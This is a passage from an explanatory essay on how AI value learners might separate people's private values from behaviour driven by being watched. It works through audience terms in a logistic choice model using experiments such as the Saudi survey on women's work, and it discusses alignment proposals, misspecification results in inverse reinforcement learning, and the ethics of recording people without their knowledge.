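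All of these differences except the one in employment are statistically significant. Among men who had not overestimated support, sign-ups rose from 21% without the information to 34% with it, while among those who had, sign-ups changed little (31% and 28%). This is consistent with the men having held back because of what they thought others believed, but the difference between the two groups' responses could be due to chance.

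Both groups of men still had an audience. They made their choice anonymously, but other people would be able to see if a wife went out to work, so *w* was 1 for both groups in the logistic formula. The information changed *A*, because the men who received it expected less disapproval, and the log-odds of signing up rose by 0.43. An audience term therefore depends on what people believe about their audience, and a single fact can change it.

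Suppose a naive learner had only a record of which wives went out to work. It would infer from the 8% who did that these husbands strongly opposed it, with a net value of about −2.4. It would learn a norm that most of the husbands did not hold. If an assistant based on this learner left such jobs out of the listings it showed families, fewer women would take them, and the men would have even less reason to revise their guesses.

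The gap between 87% and 8% overstates how far these men were acting against their own wishes. The survey asked whether women should be allowed to work outside the home, not whether a man wanted his own wife to. Even among the men who had seen the group's answers, 68% took the gift card. The later results also depend on what husbands told an interviewer. Men who had learned that their neighbors approved may have been more willing to mention a job application, and only 11 wives in one group and 2 in the other were reported to have interviewed for a job.

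The men might also have given answers they thought the researchers wanted. To check this, Bursztyn and colleagues used a list experiment in a national survey of about 1,500 men. Some participants reported only how many statements on a list they agreed with, and a random part of this group had the statement about women's work on their list. The difference in average counts estimates the share of men who support the statement without revealing any individual's answer. The estimate was 80%, close to the 82% who agreed when asked directly.

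In another experiment, a Saudi survey company offered about 300 women a one-day job, either phoning people from home or, for 20% more pay, interviewing them in malls. About 18% chose the malls. The share was 15 percentage points higher among women who had first read that 82% of young married men supported women working outside the home. A learner trained only on husbands' behavior, public or private, would have had no direct evidence of what the women wanted.

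A later survey of male and female students in Riyadh, *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, largely reproduced the finding that people underestimate support for women working. Results differed markedly for questions about how a woman's job affects her family, so the finding may not extend to every opinion about working mothers.

Bursztyn and colleagues found that men who often discussed the subject with friends and relatives misjudged support only slightly, while those who rarely discussed it were far off. More open discussion might therefore have corrected the misperception. The finding supports Elster's case for public debate, but not learning from displayed conduct where people stay silent.

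### Choices that nobody watches

Private choices can be misleading too. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang had people choose anonymously whether they would get $6 and a partner $1, or both would get $5. About 74% chose the equal split, which looks like evidence that most people will give up a dollar to be fair.

In another version, the chooser still got $6 from A and $5 from B, but did not know which option was better for the partner. Either A paid the partner $1 and B paid $5, or the reverse, with equal probability. Choosers could find out for free by clicking a button, but 44% did not click. When the payoffs were the same as in the original version, only 38% chose B.

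A learner would infer a net value of about 1.0 for the fair option from the first version and −0.5 from the second, even though the money at stake was the same and the choices were anonymous in both. Many choosers seem to have wanted to avoid feeling selfish more than they wanted their partner to have the money, and avoiding that feeling was easier when they didn't know the payoffs. If they were in effect their own audience, *w* is not 0 even when nobody else is watching.

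These groups were small, with 19 choosers in the first and 16 in the second, but later research supports the main finding. In a 2023 meta-analysis of similar experiments, Linh Vu and colleagues found that 40% of participants avoided information about how their choices would affect others. People acted altruistically about 16 percentage points less often when they could avoid this information.

Private preferences can also adapt to what is possible. Elster uses the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. A hidden camera would show a fox with no interest in grapes, and a learner would infer that keeping them out of reach did the fox no harm. Some of the Saudi women who worked from home may have preferred it, and others may have stopped considering anything else. A learner couldn't tell the two groups apart from records of their unwatched behavior at home.

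### What AI researchers propose to learn instead

Several writers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the right goals, have proposed targets other than displayed norms or private choices. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell argues that machines should aim to satisfy human preferences while remaining uncertain what they are, and should treat human behavior as evidence about them. Russell defines preferences as how people would rank whole future lives, so neither private littering nor public tidiness would settle what someone prefers. Following Harsanyi, Russell also cautiously suggests a form of laundering, in which machines would give no weight to the pleasure people take in others' suffering.

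A machine that accounts for its own uncertainty about what people value has a reason to ask them before it acts. But it can consider only the explanations of their behavior that its designers gave it. If none of these allows for people acting differently when they are watched, more records of their behavior will make the machine more confident in a wrong answer, as happened with the office microwave.

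In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel distinguishes a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. Gabriel argues that because people disagree about morality, the task is to find fair principles they could still endorse. A displayed norm would then be a candidate for such a principle, but it would not be justified just because people follow it in public.

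Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposes that a powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, but only where those wishes agree. The Saudi experiment resembles a tiny extrapolation of this kind, since it gave men one fact and recorded how their choices changed. The researchers knew which fact the men had wrong because they had measured it. A full extrapolation would have to supply countless facts, and people's wishes might depend on which facts they learned first.

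In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton argue that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, rather than people's preferences, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. People already judge doctors and teachers by the standards of their roles. The proposal also lets people ask machines to follow standards that they don't follow themselves, as participants may have done when they rejected unfair offers while training an AI.

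But negotiation could reproduce a misperceived norm. If the Riyadh husbands had met to agree on standards for a job-search assistant, each might have argued for what he thought the others wanted. To avoid this, they would have needed to see the results of the anonymous survey first.

*Resource-Rational Contractualism* (2025), a later paper by Sydney Levine and colleagues, tries to make such agreements practical. Real agreement among everyone affected takes time and resources, so the paper proposes that AI systems approximate it with shortcuts that give up some accuracy to save effort. A displayed norm could serve as one of these shortcuts in routine cases, but it would have been a poor one in Riyadh.

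*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), by Joe Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, calls for models that distinguish lasting values from passing preferences and represent how people's social setting affects their choices. The second feature is close to an audience term, which would represent the effect of being observed. Such a model would still need evidence to distinguish a lasting value from a lasting fear of other people's disapproval.

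Ghafouri and colleagues argued in 2026 that annotators often have no genuine preference, which is a problem for any method that treats their answers as evidence of one. Role-based standards are less affected, because people can agree on how an assistant should behave even when none of them had a preference beforehand.

### Would people endorse the norm without the pressure?

Gabriel's and Yudkowsky's proposals both suggest a way to tell which displayed norms improve on private conduct. A norm might qualify only if people would endorse it on reflection, when they are well informed and need not fear punishment for rejecting it.

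The norm against women working outside the home fails this test in Riyadh, since most of the men rejected it when they could answer anonymously. Hand hygiene would very probably pass. Giving at the door is harder to classify, because people may endorse supporting a children's hospital but not the pressure to give, which left the average household worse off. The result there depends on which of the two the question describes.

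Like the students' ratings of harassment training, endorsement doesn't show how much people would give up for a norm. A machine could reasonably learn from the Riyadh survey that it should never hide jobs outside the home from women. But to learn how a family weighs a job against a long commute, it would need data on what family members do when they have both options, and on which of them bears the burden.

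The test works less well for norms that have shaped the people who judge them. The New Republic's review describes Kuran's evidence that Hindu ideology led many people at the bottom of the caste system to accept their deprivation as fair. Some of them might have endorsed the system even in an anonymous survey. Elster's case for hypocrisy relies on much the same process, in which speakers come to believe what they first said under pressure. Anyone who uses the test to count the speakers' new beliefs as an improvement needs a reason not to count the acceptance of caste as one too.

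The reason could be how people came to endorse the norm. Elster wants to exclude preferences that people formed by conforming to others or by adapting to what was possible, but he admits he cannot say what makes a preference autonomous. Nobody grows up free of social pressure, so strictly excluding preferences shaped by it would rule out every norm, including the one against littering.

Baron (1996), in *Norm-endorsement utilitarianism and the nature of utility*, avoids this problem by asking which moral norms people would endorse if they had no prior moral commitments. Baron argues they would choose norms that help satisfy all their nonmoral goals. Someone with no prior belief in caste, for example, would have little reason to accept a place at the bottom of it. But no survey can reach people without moral commitments, so a machine would have to estimate what they would endorse, and its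 estimate would depend heavily on its designers' theory. The nonmoral goals may also have adapted to what people can get, like the fox's.

A more practical version would give extra weight to the people a norm burdens, and would ask them only after they had seen some alternatives. The Saudi recruitment experiment did part of this by offering women a real choice between two jobs and giving some of them accurate information about what men thought. But a woman who took the job in the mall could still face sanctions from her family.

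The test can also favor a displayed norm over private behavior. Suppose an assistant plays the second version of Dana, Weber and Kuang's game for its owner, who says that people should be fair but never clicks the button. If the assistant copies the owner, it will take the $6 without checking what the partner gets. If it follows the norm the owner endorses, it will click, and will give up a dollar whenever that gets the partner four dollars more. Designers could find out which behavior people want by having them instruct the assistant in private before it plays, with the possible payoffs in front of them.

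## What a learner needs in order to remove the effect of an audience

After designers decide whether a machine should follow displayed norms or private tradeoffs, they still have to measure the difference between the two. For the office microwave, they can do this with one subtraction if the records show when the person felt watched.

### Records with and without labels

Suppose a learner has 200 labeled records of one person using the microwave. The person scrubbed it on 60 of 100 watched occasions and 30 of 100 unwatched ones. As before, the unwatched rate gives a net value of −0.85, and the difference in log-odds between the two rates gives an audience term of 1.25. With this many records, the 95% confidence interval for the audience term is about 0.7 to 1.8, so the learner can be sure of its sign but not its exact size.

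The watched records add nothing to the estimate of the net value, but they are useful when the learner has seen an act only in front of others. If the same person wipes the kitchen counter 70% of the time in front of colleagues, the log-odds are 0.85. Subtracting the audience effect of 1.25 leaves −0.41, or a 40% chance of wiping it when alone. That estimate is right only if this person cares as much about being seen wiping counters as about being seen scrubbing microwaves.

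Without labels showing which occasions were watched, the learner has only one overall rate. If half of the occasions were watched, that rate is 45%, and people with many different combinations of watched and unwatched behavior could have produced it.

| Rate when alone | Rate when watched | Net value | Audience term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 45% | −0.20 | 0 |
| 30% | 60% | −0.85 | 1.25 |
| 20% | 70% | −1.39 | 2.23 |
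| 60% | 30% | 0.41 | −1.25 |

The person in the last row likes a clean microwave but is embarrassed to be seen scrubbing it. Even with the information that exactly half of the occasions were watched, a learner couldn't rule this person out.

The timing of the records may help a little. Suppose colleagues are either in all day or out all day, and the person uses the microwave twice a day. The person would then scrub it both times on 22.5% of days, compared with about 20% if every day were alike. With enough data, a learner could work out from this small difference that the person scrubs 30% of the time on some days and 60% on others. It still couldn't determine which rate belongs to the watched days, and the person's mood or workload could produce the same pattern.

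The labels also have to reflect what the person believed. Suppose the kitchen was empty on every occasion labeled "unwatched", but on half of them the person heard footsteps and expected someone to walk in. The rate across all these occasions would be 45% instead of 30%. The learner would estimate a net value of −0.20 and an audience term of 0.61, less than half the true figure.

### Extra motive or extra care

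Being watched may also make people choose more carefully. More care can't explain the rise from 30% to 60% by itself, but it could work alongside an added motive. The formula then needs another term:

log-odds of the act = *k* × (*b* − *c* + *A* × *w*)

Here *k* measures how closely choices follow the person's motives. It is 1 when the person is alone and may be higher when they are watched. Two rates can't determine three unknowns (the net value, the audience term and the watched value of *k*), so the learner also needs to see how people respond when the cost of the act changes.

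Suppose scrubbing the microwave takes one, two or three minutes, depending on the mess, and each minute makes the job worth 1 less to the person. The table shows how often the person would scrub if being watched added only a motive, and how often if it also doubled *k*.

| Minutes of scrubbing | Alone | Watched, same care | Watched, double the care |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 80% | 92% |
| 2 | 30% | 60% | 60% |
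| 3 | 14% | 36% | 17% |

A learner that saw only two-minute messes couldn't tell the last two columns apart. With all three kinds of mess, it can plot the log-odds against the minutes and get a straight line for each column. The slope measures care. The log-odds fall by 1 per minute in the first two columns and by 2 in the last.

The point where the line crosses zero is the longest scrub the person considers worth doing. It is 1.15 minutes when the person is alone, 2.41 when they are watched and take the same care, and 2.20 when they are watched and take double the care. The audience term is the distance between the alone and watched crossing points, which is 1.25 minutes with the same care and 1.05 with double the care. A learner that ignored the change in care would overstate the audience term by about a fifth.

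This method assumes that onlookers approve equally of every scrub, however long it takes. If a three-minute scrub impresses them more than a one-minute wipe, the watched line will be flatter, and the learner will wrongly conclude that people choose less carefully when watched. It could check by measuring how carefully people make a choice that nobody judges, such as whether to walk to a nearer or a farther microwave.

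### Why behavior alone cannot separate values from mistakes

These calculations assume that people's choices follow their values according to the logistic rule. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed how much depends on such an assumption. They explain behavior using a reward function, which describes what a person wants, and a planner, which describes how those wants lead to actions, including all of the person's biases and mistakes.

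One theorem is that for any behavior and any reward function, some planner produces that behavior when given that reward. The proof takes one line, because one possible planner produces the observed behavior regardless of the reward. More behavioral data can't help the learner identify the reward, because the theorem already assumes that the learner knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

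Scientists usually deal with far-fetched explanations by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could specify both the planner and the reward function. They found that three absurd explanations are about as short as any explanation can be:

- The person wants nothing and simply behaves this way.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at every moment, and always succeeds.
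- The person wants to avoid doing what they do at every moment, and always fails.

Every sensible explanation also has a counterpart of about the same length, in which the person wants the opposite of everything and chooses the actions least likely to achieve it. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, though they don't prove, that a sensible explanation must be longer than the absurd ones because it has to describe human biases in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for goods, and the explanation would have to cover why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

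Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs what they call normative assumptions, about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behavior. The learner can't get these from observation. People often agree about each other's mistakes, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as a sign that people already share such assumptions.

Labels don't get around the theorem, because it applies to behavior in watched and unwatched situations alike. They help only if the learner also assumes that the person values a clean microwave equally in both situations and that their unwatched choices express this value. Someone could just as well assume that the watched choices express it. Then the person's net value is 0.41, and laziness lowers it by 1.25 when nobody is watching. Both accounts fit every record perfectly. The data determine the size of the gap but not which situation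 distorts the person's choices, so a designer who thinks that people forget their principles when alone will treat solitude as the distortion.

### How much harm a wrong model does

A learner doesn't need a perfect model of behavior to reach useful conclusions. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which errors the standard models can tolerate when data are unlimited. A learner that uses the logistic rule will correctly identify the best course of action as long as people choose the best option in each situation more often than any other, regardless of how often they choose each of the remaining options.

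The person who cleans the microwave 30% of the time when alone and 60% of the time in company fails this condition, because in company they usually do what they would rather not do. Someone who goes from 10% to 40% meets it, so a naive learner will correctly infer that this person would rather leave the microwave dirty.

Skalse and Abate also asked when the learner would rank all possible plans correctly, not just find the best one. To do this, it can be wrong only about how noisy people's choices are. Suppose the person whose rate of cleaning the microwave rises from 10% to 40% when watched also empties the recycling 25% of the time, watched or not. Their private net values are −2.20 for the microwave and −1.10 for the recycling. A naive learner with only watched records would estimate −0.41 and −1.10. A machine using those estimates to assign this person one of the two chores would pick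 the microwave, which they like less.

Later work, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), found that a very mild error in the model can lead to a very large one in the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong and Bhatia, 2022) also constructed small biases that cause arbitrarily large errors, but it identified reasonable assumptions under which the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. The error is proportional in the microwave example, where leaving out an audience term of 0.1 makes the inferred value wrong by exactly 0.1 if every record is watched. Better models of audiences should therefore bring steady improvement, at least for simple choices like this one.

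A bias can do much less harm when the learner models it correctly. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared a learner that correctly modeled how simulated people departed from rationality with one that always assumed the logistic rule. Using the wrong model worsened the learner's inferences far more than the irrationality itself did. In one example, a shortsighted person heads for a nearby reward because they can't see a better one farther away. The logistic learner infers that the nearby reward must be almost as good as the distant one. A learner that models the person's shortsightedness avoids this mistake.

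Observation can also remove options instead of changing how people feel about them. An employee whose monitored computer blocks private email will never open it during working hours. If the learner treats the option as available, it will infer that the employee isn't interested in private messages. Adding an audience term would not correct this error, because the employee couldn't have opened the email. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) found that wrong assumptions about people's options can even push a learner toward the opposite of what those people want.

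### Decisions that don't need an exact answer

A learner can often narrow down a person's values without determining them exactly. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) use the term "feasible set" for all the rewards that fit the data. Most existing methods pick one reward from this set arbitrarily and treat it as the true one. A naive learner does something similar when it sets the audience term to zero. Lazzati and Metelli propose choosing the action that does the least harm in the worst case across the feasible set.

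Suppose a learner only has records of a person being watched, in which the person scrubs the microwave 60% of the time, but data from other offices show that the audience term lies between 0 and 2. The net value of scrubbing could be anything from −1.59 to 0.41. A machine that scrubs on the person's behalf risks a loss of 1.59, while one that leaves the microwave dirty risks only 0.41, so leaving it is safer. If the audience term could be at most 0.5, the net value would lie between −0.09 and 0.41, and scrubbing would be safer. A rough estimate of how strongly people react to an audience can therefore be enough to choose between the two actions.

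Lazzati and Metelli call the smallest worst-case loss the uninformativeness of the data for a particular use. It is 0.41 in the first case and 0.09 in the second. It can be zero even when the learner is still quite uncertain. If the learner had unlabeled records with a rate of 45%, and knew that half were watched and that the audience term was between 0 and 2, the net value would lie between −1.25 and −0.20, so the machine should leave the microwave dirty whatever the exact figure. It would need more information to weigh the scrubbing against another chore.

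When the data aren't informative enough, the learner has to decide what to observe next. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) builds on earlier proofs that observing someone in as few as two sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity about their rewards. Its method first tries each available environment to get a rough estimate, then requests demonstrations where they would most reduce the remaining uncertainty. In tests, it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn an equally transferable reward.

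The environments in these proofs differ in how the world responds to people's actions, but the rewards stay the same. The result can extend to audiences if the learner's list of things people might care about includes being seen doing the act. A kitchen with colleagues in it and an empty one then count as different environments. The method also assumes that the learner is given the correct noise level for people's choices, and an audience might change that level.

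In the office kitchen example, the learner gains more from extra unwatched records than from extra watched ones. With 900 watched records and 20 unwatched ones, the standard error of the audience term is 0.49. Adding 900 watched records would leave it at 0.49, but adding 20 unwatched ones would reduce it to 0.35.

### Learning from people whose rewards are known

A learner can also avoid assuming a model of behavior by training on examples in which it already knows what people were trying to achieve. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a neural network on behavior paired with the true rewards. One part condenses a person's behavior into a summary of the task, and another uses the summary to predict the reward in any situation. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data and under standard assumptions, no other method would do better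 on average. The method doesn't require a description of how people behave, but people must behave the same way during training and later use.

In robotics tasks, one system inferred rewards even from very poor demonstrations about as accurately as those demonstrations allowed. But if donors who would freely give $3 or $6 all give $10 at the door, even the best possible system can't tell them apart, so it can only predict the average of what they would freely give.

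To apply the method to audiences, researchers could film volunteers among colleagues and secretly pay each one a different amount for every clean microwave. The network would learn how watched behavior relates to the payments. But volunteers also have their own feelings about clean microwaves, which the researchers don't know. The method suits tasks in which payment is nearly all that matters to people, whereas audiences affect behavior most when people have moral or social reasons to act. The method could also fail if strangers watched the volunteers but managers watched the people whose records the system later used.

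### Ali and Bénabou's case for some privacy

Organizations often make good conduct visible to encourage it, which can make it harder for them to learn what people value. Ali and Bénabou (2020), in *Image versus Information*, model a planner, such as a government or a charity, that wants people to contribute to a public good. The planner also wants to learn how much they value the good so that it can decide how much to contribute itself. It chooses how visible people's contributions will be, then observes the average contribution. In the version of the model where people know how much they value the good, and all care equally about their image, the average is

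average contribution = *v* + *θ* + *x* × *ξ* × *μ*

Here *v* is people's average public spirit, and *θ* is how much they value this particular good, which the planner wants to learn. Visibility is *x*, *μ* is how much people care about their image, and *ξ* is how much observers' opinion of a person improves with each extra unit that person gives. The product *xμξ* is an audience term for the whole population.

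If *μ* never changed, the planner could subtract this product and recover *θ* exactly, however visible the contributions were. But people's concern for their image can shift unpredictably, for example when public shaming spreads on social media. If contributions then rise, the planner can't tell whether people value the good more or care more about their reputations. Its estimate of *θ* is wrong by *x* × *ξ* times the unexpected change in *μ*, so the error grows with visibility.

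The planner should therefore rely less on behavior, and more on what it already knew, as visibility increases. The weight it should give to behavior is

weight = *U* / (*U* + *x*² × *ξ*² × *V*)

where *U* is the variance of the planner's own estimate of *θ* before it sees the contributions, and *V* is the variance of *μ*. Suppose *U* and *V* are both 1, *ξ* is 0.5, and *μ* averages 4.

| Visibility | Average rise in contributions | Weight the planner should give to behavior |
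|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 2 | 80% |
| 2 | 4 | 50% |
| 4 | 8 | 20% |

Ali and Bénabou prove that the planner's best level of visibility is above zero but lower than it would be if the planner could observe *μ*. *Image Versus Information* (2016), an earlier version of the paper, concludes that a fast-changing society should generally keep more privacy than a static one. But if unpredictability rises from an already intermediate level, the planner may respond by making contributions more visible, since there is less information left to protect.

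The planner accepts some loss of information because it wants the contributions. A value learner with no stake in how people behave would choose no visibility at all. Differences in how much people care about their image also cancel out in the average, which is all the planner needs, but a learner that serves individuals can't average them away, as the students' political opinions showed.

### How human observers correct for an audience

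In the full version of Ali and Bénabou's model, people differ in how much they care about their image, and observers know this. As conduct becomes more visible, observers give less credit for each good deed because it is more likely to be for show. Kraft-Todd, Kleiman-Weiner and Young (2023), in *Virtue Discounting*, tested whether real observers do the same. Across 14 online experiments with 9,360 participants, people read about a woman who had done things such as donating blood or dividing work evenly. Some read that she had acted in public, and others that she had acted in private. They then rated her generosity or impartiality from 0 to 100.

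The average rating was 72 for public acts and 82 for private ones. The difference was larger for generosity (84 in private, 71 in public) than for impartiality (80 and 73). In two of the experiments, another group was told nothing about who knew of the acts. This group rated the generous woman about the same as the group told she had acted in private, and about 6 points higher than the group told she had acted in public. For generosity, at least, people seem to lower their ratings of public acts rather than raise their ratings of private ones.

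The averages may overstate how much people correct for an audience without prompting, because some experiments described the woman as motivated by reputation. The ratings also can't show whether people corrected by the right amount, since the woman was fictional and had no true level of generosity.

Kraft-Todd and colleagues had predicted the smaller correction for impartiality. They reasoned that a person who treats others equally may just be doing what everyone expects, while generosity looks more like an attempt to impress. That reasoning could mislead a learner, because hospital staff are also expected to clean their hands, yet their audience terms were among the largest in the hygiene studies.

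People are less skeptical of the motives behind public good deeds when they imagine being judged for their own. *People are More Skeptical of Others’ Public Virtue Motivations than Their Own* (Law, Wylie and colleagues, 2025) reports four studies with 2,511 participants. In two of them, people expected observers to see their public good deeds as more principled and less motivated by reputation than other participants judged such deeds to be. The difference disappeared in the last study, where the same people made both judgments side by side. Designers who ask people how much an audience affects them might therefore get estimates that are too low. Asking people about themselves and others together could help.

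Observers also weigh social motives against practical ones. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, presented short stories in which, for example, two people bite from the same burrito. They might be very hungry, have no knife, or be close enough not to mind. In the model, physical effort and social discomfort add up to make an act less appealing, and the discomfort shrinks as the relationship becomes more intimate. The model captured people's inferences across six experiments with 1,554 participants.

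Chen and colleagues' discomfort term works much like an audience term, but it depends on the relationship between the people acting rather than on who sees them. When observers know that the two people sharing the burrito are only coworkers, they infer a stronger desire for the food. Similarly, an audience-aware learner attributes more of the behavior to private values when it learns that nobody was watching. Both inferences require knowing what else the people could have done. Chen and colleagues used a language model to list the alternatives for each story, and a value learner could do the same to reduce mistakes about people's options.

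### Collecting unwatched comparisons

The most direct way to measure an audience term is to collect a private comparison sample, which can sometimes be done without a camera. Hospital dispensers can count how often staff clean their hands without recording who did it, and a clean microwave after lunch is evidence that someone scrubbed it. Group data like these give the average audience term, which may be enough to correct a total but not to learn what one person values.

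A learner needs more records to detect a smaller audience effect. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting the microwave's audience term of 1.25, it needs about 45 watched and 45 unwatched records. For an audience term of 0.19, the average in the medical studies, it needs about 1,700 of each if people do the act about half the time. These figures assume the records are independent, so the learner would need more if many came from the same person on the same day.

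Watched and unwatched occasions can differ in other ways. Colleagues may crowd into the kitchen at noon, when the microwave is dirtiest and takes longest to scrub. The comparison would then understate the audience term, because cleaning takes more effort on the watched occasions. Randomizing visibility avoids this bias. Researchers use a lottery to decide when an observer will be present or a camera will run, and they tell people truthfully whether they are being watched.

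Some people won't take in what they have been told. Suppose only 60% notice that the camera is running, and the rest behave as if they were alone. The rate on camera days would be 48%, and comparing it directly with the 30% on other days would give an audience term of 0.77. If the researchers asked afterwards who had noticed, they could divide the 18-point difference by 0.6 to get 30 points. That recovers the watched rate of 60% and the audience term of 1.25, provided that the people who didn't notice would have reacted like those who did.

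The same lottery could decide who will see each person's footage. One group's recordings might go only to a training program, another's to coworkers and another's to a manager. Each comparison would measure a different audience term. If each person experiences several of these conditions, the learner can also estimate how individuals differ. But habits may carry over from one condition to the next, as they seem to have for police officers who wore cameras on only some shifts. Researchers should therefore leave gaps between conditions and vary their order.

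Ali and Bénabou's planner has to choose one level of visibility for everyone. A hospital could instead audit most wards, choose a few others at random, tell staff there that no auditor would come, and count only total dispenser use. It would keep most of the improvement in hygiene while learning how staff behave without an audit. It could also repeat the comparison each year to see whether the effect of the audits had changed.

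Long recordings are easier to arrange, but a decline in good behavior over time could come from fatigue or from people getting used to the camera. Researchers could distinguish the two by stopping the recording and restarting it at random times. If the camera matters, conduct should improve each time recording restarts, whereas fatigue alone should make conduct continue to decline.

### Recording people without their knowledge

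A hidden camera would produce the records a learner needs most, since *w* is 0 when people don't know they are being recorded. But recording people without their knowledge is objectionable because they can't consent to it, and asking for their consent would reveal the camera and make the records less useful.

Asking people for permission after observing them solves only part of the problem. The researchers have already intruded by then, and people can withhold whatever embarrasses them. The data would then be biased by what people leave out instead of by how they react to being observed, as with the microwave records that had deletions.

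People could also agree in advance to be recorded on, say, 5 unannounced days in the coming year. Some would soon forget the arrangement, but others might feel watched all year. Researchers could check for this by comparing the recorded days with a period in which they had promised not to record. People with more to hide would probably be more likely to refuse, so the volunteers might not be representative.

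Counters that never identify anyone are less intrusive, but they don't remove the need for consent. In a ward with two nurses on the night shift, a dispenser's total is nearly a record of what each nurse did. Staff who knew this might feel watched by the dispenser too. Researchers could combine the totals from many wards before anyone sees them, but they would learn less about each ward.

Covert recording can also spoil later data. In Ali and Bénabou's model, people's behavior depends on whether they think, "rightly or wrongly", that others might observe them. If office workers discovered a hidden camera in their kitchen, they might suspect another one long after it was removed. Records of someone alone in the kitchen would then no longer give a learner a private baseline.
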